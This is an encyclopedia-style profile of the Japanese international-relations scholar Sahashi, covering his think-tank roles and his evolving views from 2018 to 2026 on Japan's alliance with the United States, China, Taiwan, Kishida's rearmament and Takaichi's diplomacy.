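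In March 2023, Sahashi and three co-authors published a questionnaire survey on how companies managed their supply chains and technical know-how. It appeared as a discussion paper of the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a government-backed institute where he was once a faculty fellow. Most of his other publications are about governments. The survey dealt with a practical side of economic security, since companies hold much of the technology that governments want to protect and make most of the decisions about where to buy parts.

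In January 2024, Sahashi wrote an article for the magazine *Wedge* on how to deal with "economic coercion", where one country threatens another's trade to get its way. In September 2025, he published an article on the second Trump administration's China strategy and economic security, one of several he wrote that year on Trump's return and the US–China rivalry.

### Think tanks

His longest think-tank connection is with JCIE, a Tokyo organisation that promotes policy dialogue between Japan and other countries, where he is a research fellow and board member. JCIE lists two of his papers from 2011, one on China's rise and the region's changing security arrangements and one on regional security cooperation. In January 2015 he and James Gannon edited *Looking for Leadership*, a JCIE book on the problem of political leadership in Japan. He had written about this problem in a 2013 article on the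 Democratic Party of Japan's foreign policy and its failed attempt to put politicians in charge of policy.

At JIIA he is principal investigator for American affairs, leading research and writing some of it. He also published his yearly chapters on America's Taiwan policy there.

Sahashi is a senior visiting fellow at the policy institute of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Several of his profiles use the institute's older name, the 21st Century Policy Institute. He had already written for Keidanren's members in May 2018, when he expressed concern about the conciliatory mood around the planned US–North Korea summit, and in January 2021, when he wrote about US–China rivalry and the future of the international order.

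Sahashi is a nonresident scholar in the Asia Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank that published an article of his in March 2026. He also sits on the board of advisers of the National Bureau of Asian Research, a private American research organisation.

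## Views on Japan's choices between Washington and Beijing, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, Sahashi has advised Japan to keep its alliance with the United States and stay on workable terms with China. During Trump's first term, he feared that the United States would push its confrontation with China too far. In the second, he was more afraid that it would give up on the international order, and he put more weight on Japan's autonomy and its ties with other middle powers.

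### Restraining the rivalry, 2018–2023

In December 2018, twelve days after Trump and Xi agreed on a 90-day truce in their trade war, Sahashi published an essay on Nippon.com. Its Japanese title called for diplomacy to keep the two countries from excessive confrontation. In the English version, *Keeping the Lid on US-China Trade Tensions*, he welcomed America's new alertness to China, which Japan had been urging for a decade. But he saw no agreed aim behind it. Economic nationalists, conservatives who wanted to preserve the American-led order, and human-rights activists all favoured a hard line for different reasons. He asked whether China could satisfy Washington by ending its trade surplus and unfair practices, or would have to change its political system too.

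Sahashi thought Trump might let the negotiations drag on, but he also feared a rash decision made in panic over China's challenge to American supremacy. Sanctions and counter-sanctions could then cause a serious economic slowdown. He advised Japan to keep reminding Washington that a lasting regional order needs inclusion and persuasion as well as competition, and to urge it not to give up hope that China would change.

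In 2019 he turned this into a longer list of recommendations in *The Indo-Pacific in Japan's Foreign Policy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper is about the "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's policy of promoting common rules, trade and maritime security from East Asia to Africa. Sahashi pointed out that the Japanese government's official list of aims put prosperity ahead of security and mentioned the rule of law but not democracy or human rights. The government had also stopped calling the policy a "strategy" while it was repairing relations with Beijing. The Trump administration used the same slogan mainly for competition with China.

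Sahashi thought Japan's biggest fear was perhaps that the United States would tighten its controls on investment, technology and the movement of people, and apply them unilaterally to foreign companies. Tokyo also worried that Trump would strike a deal with Beijing that cut the American trade deficit but did not address China's subsidies and forced technology transfers.

He recommended that Japan and the United States talk candidly about China, both officially and through think tanks, and agree with Australia on who would help which countries to police their seas and govern themselves better. He wanted Japan to encourage the United States to ratify the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the trade agreement Trump had abandoned. He said Japan should press China to meet international standards in its development aid, but also consider joint projects with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas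 infrastructure programme. He wanted Tokyo to persuade Washington that China could be a partner in helping poorer countries where no strategic interests were at stake. He also proposed that Japan support mobile networks in emerging economies, work more closely with the Pacific islands and take a lead on climate change. Several of these ideas depended on persuading an administration whose trade policy he described as "America First" to change its position.

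By November 2020 he expected less from persuasion. In *Japan's strategy amid US-China confrontation*, Sahashi wrote that Japan had only a peripheral influence on the rivalry, which would probably last at least another decade. He thought Japan might join other countries in shaping rules on trade or the environment, but that this would not stop the confrontation. The article appeared in an English-language journal run by Peking University, which published a Chinese translation a year later. He had made much the same case in May 2020 in an essay for ICDS (2020), an Estonian think tank.

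Sahashi's main argument was that Japan wants a stable and economically connected region, and that its alliance with the United States is its most important tool for achieving this. He disagreed with scholars who see Japan chiefly as building up its power to balance China's. He cited 1972, when Japan established relations with Beijing without giving up the alliance, and the 1990s, when it was the first G7 country to restore normal ties with China. He also cited Abe, who strengthened Japan's defences but visited Beijing in 2018 and looked for common projects.

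The article predicts more than it recommends, but he clearly supports the course it describes. Japan would strengthen the alliance and link it to partners such as Australia and Britain. It would write rules on trade and data with other advanced economies, and continue non-sensitive trade with China. He warned that a stronger alliance network could divide Asia if Japan did nothing else, because most countries outside it did not want to take sides. He also told his Chinese readers bluntly that Beijing did not seem to understand how badly the Japanese public thought of it, or that its behaviour at sea had made this worse.

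In September 2023 he published "Managing in the Middle", a short article on Japan's approach to the rivalry, in the quarterly *Global Asia*. He had written in 2020 that Japan had no intention of keeping an equal distance from the two powers, so the title should not be read as a call for neutrality. Also in September 2023, he asked in the journal *Gaiko* whether multilateral cooperation could still work when the rivalry was pushing countries into small groups.

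The journalist Hiroyuki Akita argued in *US-China Confrontation and Japan's Future Course* (2019) that Japan should keep its China policy consistent with Washington's and help the United States compete over advanced technology. He worried that the two powers would settle important matters without consulting Japan, as they had in 1971, but he still wanted stronger ties with Beijing to prevent a serious clash. Sahashi was more worried about what American technology controls would cost Japan.

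The political scientists Yoshihide Soeya and Mike Mochizuki take a softer line. In *Tokyo Needs to Focus On Its Role As a Middle Power* (Soeya, 2023), they explain that they formed a research group in 2018 because they feared a military clash and thought Japan's public debate lacked balance. The group's report, *Asia's Future at a Crossroads* (2023), opens with a chapter on Asia and "middle power diplomacy". Sahashi also wants middle powers to work together, but mainly to supplement the American alliance.

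### Taiwan and the alliance

Sahashi wrote about Taiwan, the most dangerous part of the rivalry, with Michael Swaine, an American specialist on China's military then at the Carnegie Endowment. In *Remaining Aligned on the Challenges Facing Taiwan* (2019), they defended the 1979 understanding, under which Beijing treated force as a last resort while the United States and Japan kept their ties with Taiwan unofficial and stayed open to peaceful unification.

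Japan could hardly stay out of a war over Taiwan. Swaine and Sahashi wrote that to defend the island, the United States would need Tokyo's consent to use American bases in Japan and logistical and medical support from Japan's Self-Defense Forces. They therefore wanted the allies to identify their disagreements about the risks before a crisis. Trump's questioning of the "one China" policy had unnerved some Japanese observers, who did not know what outcome he wanted.

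They considered several bad outcomes. China might turn to force or economic pressure. Washington might come to support Taiwan's independence in practice, or make a deal with Beijing over Taiwan that harmed Japan's security. They thought a change in Taiwanese politics or in China's military strength would not cause the worst of these by itself, and saw a greater danger in such a change coming when the United States and China were already openly hostile. They considered a deal that harmed Japan unlikely for the foreseeable future, but by 2026 it was one of Tokyo's main worries.

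Swaine has since taken a position that would be hard to reconcile with a firm American role in Asia. In *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* (2025), he argued that Taiwan is not vital enough to American interests to justify a war with China. He wrote that Washington should keep its ambiguity for now but eventually rule out direct military intervention, while still helping Taiwan deter an attack. In January 2026, Sahashi advised strengthening the alliance, including the American promise to deter attacks on Japan.

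### Why Japan rearmed under Kishida

In December 2022, Fumio Kishida's government adopted three documents that changed Japan's defence policy. The political scientist Christopher Hughes (2024) notes that they set a target of raising defence spending to about 2 per cent of GDP by 2027, after decades near 1 per cent. They also committed Japan for the first time to a "counterstrike" capability to hit back at an attacker's territory. Kishida was an unlikely leader to make these changes because he came from the most liberal and supposedly pacifist faction of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP).

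In *Japan's Revolutionary Military Change*, Teraoka and Sahashi (2024) accept that threats from abroad pushed Japan to rearm, but think these cannot explain why it moved so fast or so far. They attribute this to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's need to survive in domestic politics. He led a minority faction, so he had to find a policy that competing groups could accept. His dovish image and support for fiscal discipline helped him do this. They conclude that a change of this speed and scale would have been unlikely without him. A conference version of the paper called the advantage of his dovish image a reverse "Nixon goes to China" effect. Nixon's anti-communist record protected him from charges of weakness when he went to Beijing, and a dove who rearms is similarly hard to attack as a warmonger.

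Other accounts support parts of this. Ogawa (2023), political editor of the *Yomiuri*, wrote that Kishida acted boldly mainly to win the support of Abe, who led a faction of about 100 members of parliament. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Abe died before the cabinet adopted the documents, although his faction remained the largest in the party. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that tens of thousands of people protested against Abe's security bills in 2015, but there were no demonstrations against Kishida's plans. This is consistent with people trusting a dove more, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had also made the public more worried about war.

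Heginbotham, Leiter and Samuels (2023) offer a rival explanation in *Pushing on an Open Door*. They see the new policy as an evolution, with some of its most dramatic parts growing out of longstanding policies. If so, another prime minister might have adopted much the same policy. The two accounts are partly compatible, because earlier governments could have set the policy's direction and Kishida its pace. But Teraoka and Sahashi's claim about what would have happened without him is hard to test.

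### Plan A and its alternatives

On 5 September 2025, Sahashi described four options for Japan at New York University's US-Asia Law Institute. Plan A was to keep the American alliance at the core of Japan's policy. Plan A+ was to keep the alliance but add other partners. Under Plan B, Japan would follow a foreign policy independent of the United States, and under Plan C, it would move closer to China.

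In *Talking Points*, the institute's edited excerpts, he favoured Plan A+. He said that managing the alliance and building up the military were no longer enough, because Japan also had to protect its trade and the international order. He saw signs that the government was already broadening its partnerships in a British aircraft carrier's recent visit to Tokyo Bay and the South Korean president's decision to visit Tokyo before Washington. But he admitted that middle powers could not fill the gap the United States was leaving, and called their cooperation an ad hoc solution that was "better than nothing".

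He did not think anyone in Japan took Plans B and C seriously. China had too little credibility with the public to replace the United States. If Japan lost confidence in Washington, he thought it was more likely to go its own way. He feared that many countries would do the same and leave the world "nearly a jungle".

Part of his worry was that the Trump administration had begun to let Nvidia and AMD sell some advanced chips to China while its allies were still expected to follow strict rules on economic security. He called the new US–Japan trade and investment agreement a bad deal for Japan and said allies now seemed to be treated worse than non-allies. He also wondered, as a taxpayer, whether Japan's large investments in America would pay off.

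He was also worried about Japanese politics, because Plan A+ depends on a stable government and he could not say who would be prime minister the following year. Sanseito, a populist party with the slogan "Japan First", had just won 9 million constituency votes in an upper house election, though he did not consider it isolationist or especially radical in foreign policy.

Sahashi had become less hopeful about China since 2018, when he had wanted Japan to urge Washington not to give up hope of change there. He now called America's old hope that China would democratise an illusion, and said Washington's change of strategy was understandable. He still opposed cutting economic ties altogether, because China offered Japan and its neighbours too many opportunities.

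### A fragmenting order

Sahashi became more pessimistic about the international order over the next few months. In New York he said that the post-Cold War order had ended, but that the order built after 1945 survived because American military power, the dollar and American companies still supported it. By January 2026 he was describing the "accelerated end" of both orders in *The World in 2026*, his slides for the Foreign Press Center Japan. He expected the world to split into one part with the United States and another without it, and he expected no country to have enough legitimacy to lead the whole world.

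He described American policy as moving from "liberal empire" to "naked imperialism". He thought the Japanese and American governments had arguably never seen the world so differently since the postwar alliance began. The Iraq War had also divided opinion, but in his view Washington now did not even try to justify its actions under international law. He thought it treated allies as instruments and expected them to spend more on defence and support the American economy.

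On China, he saw the administration as a mix of dealmakers, economic and security hawks, and believers in a clash of civilisations, with Trump as the dominant negotiator. He expected its policy to swing between deals and sudden confrontation. He advised Japan to prepare for bad scenarios, including a collapse of the talks in which Washington used Taiwan as a bargaining card, and a tacit understanding between the United States, China and Russia. He told businesses to think about the sanctions and disruption that come before a war as well as war itself, since these could matter more to them.

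His advice was still a version of Plan A+, but more detailed. He thought Japan should strengthen the alliance and cooperate economically with the United States at an acceptable cost. It should make its own defence and supply chains more secure, within what it could afford, and turn its cooperation with Europe, Canada, South Korea and Australia into lasting institutions. He also wanted Japan to help keep international organisations going and stay in contact with its neighbours.

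He complained that many commentators confused this kind of autonomy with independence from the United States, and that some politicians deliberately blurred the two. He cited calls for Japanese nuclear weapons as a sign that the argument would become more heated. He objected to independence on practical grounds, arguing that Japan would find it extremely expensive to defend itself alone.

### Takaichi, Taiwan and the Strait of Hormuz

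By then Japan was in a serious dispute with China. On 7 November 2025 the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Taiwan crisis could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. This legal category covers attacks on a close partner that threaten Japan's own survival. It would allow the government to mobilise the Self-Defense Forces without changing the current interpretation of the constitution (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Her remark therefore concerned what the law might allow and was not a promise to defend Taiwan.

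Beijing responded with economic pressure and restrictions on Japan, according to the Turkish news site Harici. Its article *Takaichi wins warm words from Trump on China but no firm guarantees* reports that Trump avoided openly backing Takaichi because he wanted a trade agreement with Xi. When she visited Washington in March 2026, she hoped to dissuade him from a deal with Beijing that would leave Japan exposed. Trump told her he would speak well of Japan when he met Xi. Sahashi called this a "moderately positive signal" but expected it to have little practical effect. He thought Japan's good standing with Trump might not settle its dispute with China, but could give Tokyo an advantage as US–China relations developed. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University was more sceptical and suggested that Trump was praising Japan to get concessions from China.

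The war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in late February complicated the visit. Washington wanted its allies to help secure the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil reaches Asia. In *Japan's Security Policy Is Still Caught Between the Alliance and Domestic Reality* (2026), an article for Carnegie dated 27 March, Sahashi described Takaichi's response as "alliance-hugging". Japan drew closer to Washington in public and through economic cooperation, but did not promise to send forces while the fighting continued. It also joined European countries in a statement on the strait, which met some of Washington's concerns without endorsing the war.

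He attributed Japan's caution to its legal limits and, above all, to public opinion. In a television network's poll on 21–22 March, 86 per cent opposed the war and 7 per cent supported it. Nine per cent wanted to send the Self-Defense Forces before a ceasefire, and another 32 per cent would accept sending them only afterwards. The public had come to accept higher defence spending as a response to China and North Korea, and he feared a Middle Eastern deployment could destroy this fragile consensus. A long war would also draw American forces and attention away from Asia.

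Sahashi was more favorable toward the $550 billion investment package than he had been in New York toward the trade and investment agreement. He now described it as a framework of loans, guarantees and joint projects. The investments might still lose money, but he said the package had helped Tokyo resist pressure over Hormuz, a diplomatic benefit he had not stressed in September. He judged the summit a precarious success because Trump could suddenly ask for more.

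By then, Takaichi had removed one of Sahashi's worries from the previous September. The LDP won two-thirds of the lower house in early 2026, which lets it override the upper house on most legislation, according to Sinopsis' *The 2026 House of Representatives Election and the Takaichi Administration*. Amending the constitution would still take two-thirds of both houses and a referendum.

Trump met Xi in Beijing that May and praised him warmly, while Xi was much more restrained, according to WBUR's *China's take on the Trump summit* (2026). They met again on 24 September. Reuters reported a mixture of optimism and wariness in the Japanese government, including a view that the meeting had achieved little. In Toyo Keizai, the journalist Kosuke Takahashi wrote that the meeting had revived the old "cork in the bottle" argument that American troops in Japan also keep Japanese military power in check.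 The two meetings fit the deal-making side of the zigzag Sahashi had forecast in January.

### Press and broadcasting

Sahashi has made many of these arguments in the Japanese press. His faculty page lists a February 2017 article in the *Nikkei*, published a month after Trump first took office, with a headline about Japan's heavy responsibility for persuading the United States. The *Asahi* asked him several times between 2017 and 2019 about North Korea and Trump's summits with its leader. In August 2019 the *Yomiuri* published his view that Japan benefits from maintaining the international order. He also sits on that newspaper's book review committee.

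He took part in programmes on the public broadcaster NHK in 2020 about Taiwan's presidential election and US–China rivalry during the pandemic, and gave commentaries there in September 2020 and February 2021. He has written for *Chuo Koron* since at least 2017, and in June 2025 he asked there whether the international order would collapse under Trump's second administration.

The Chinese-language Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* published at least seven of his commentaries between January 2018 and May 2019. The early ones were mostly about Trump's Asia policy and North Korea, but one in February 2019 ran under a headline about how difficult it would be to reverse Washington's hard line on China. He also contributed to the international section of a 2021 civics textbook for Japanese junior high schools.
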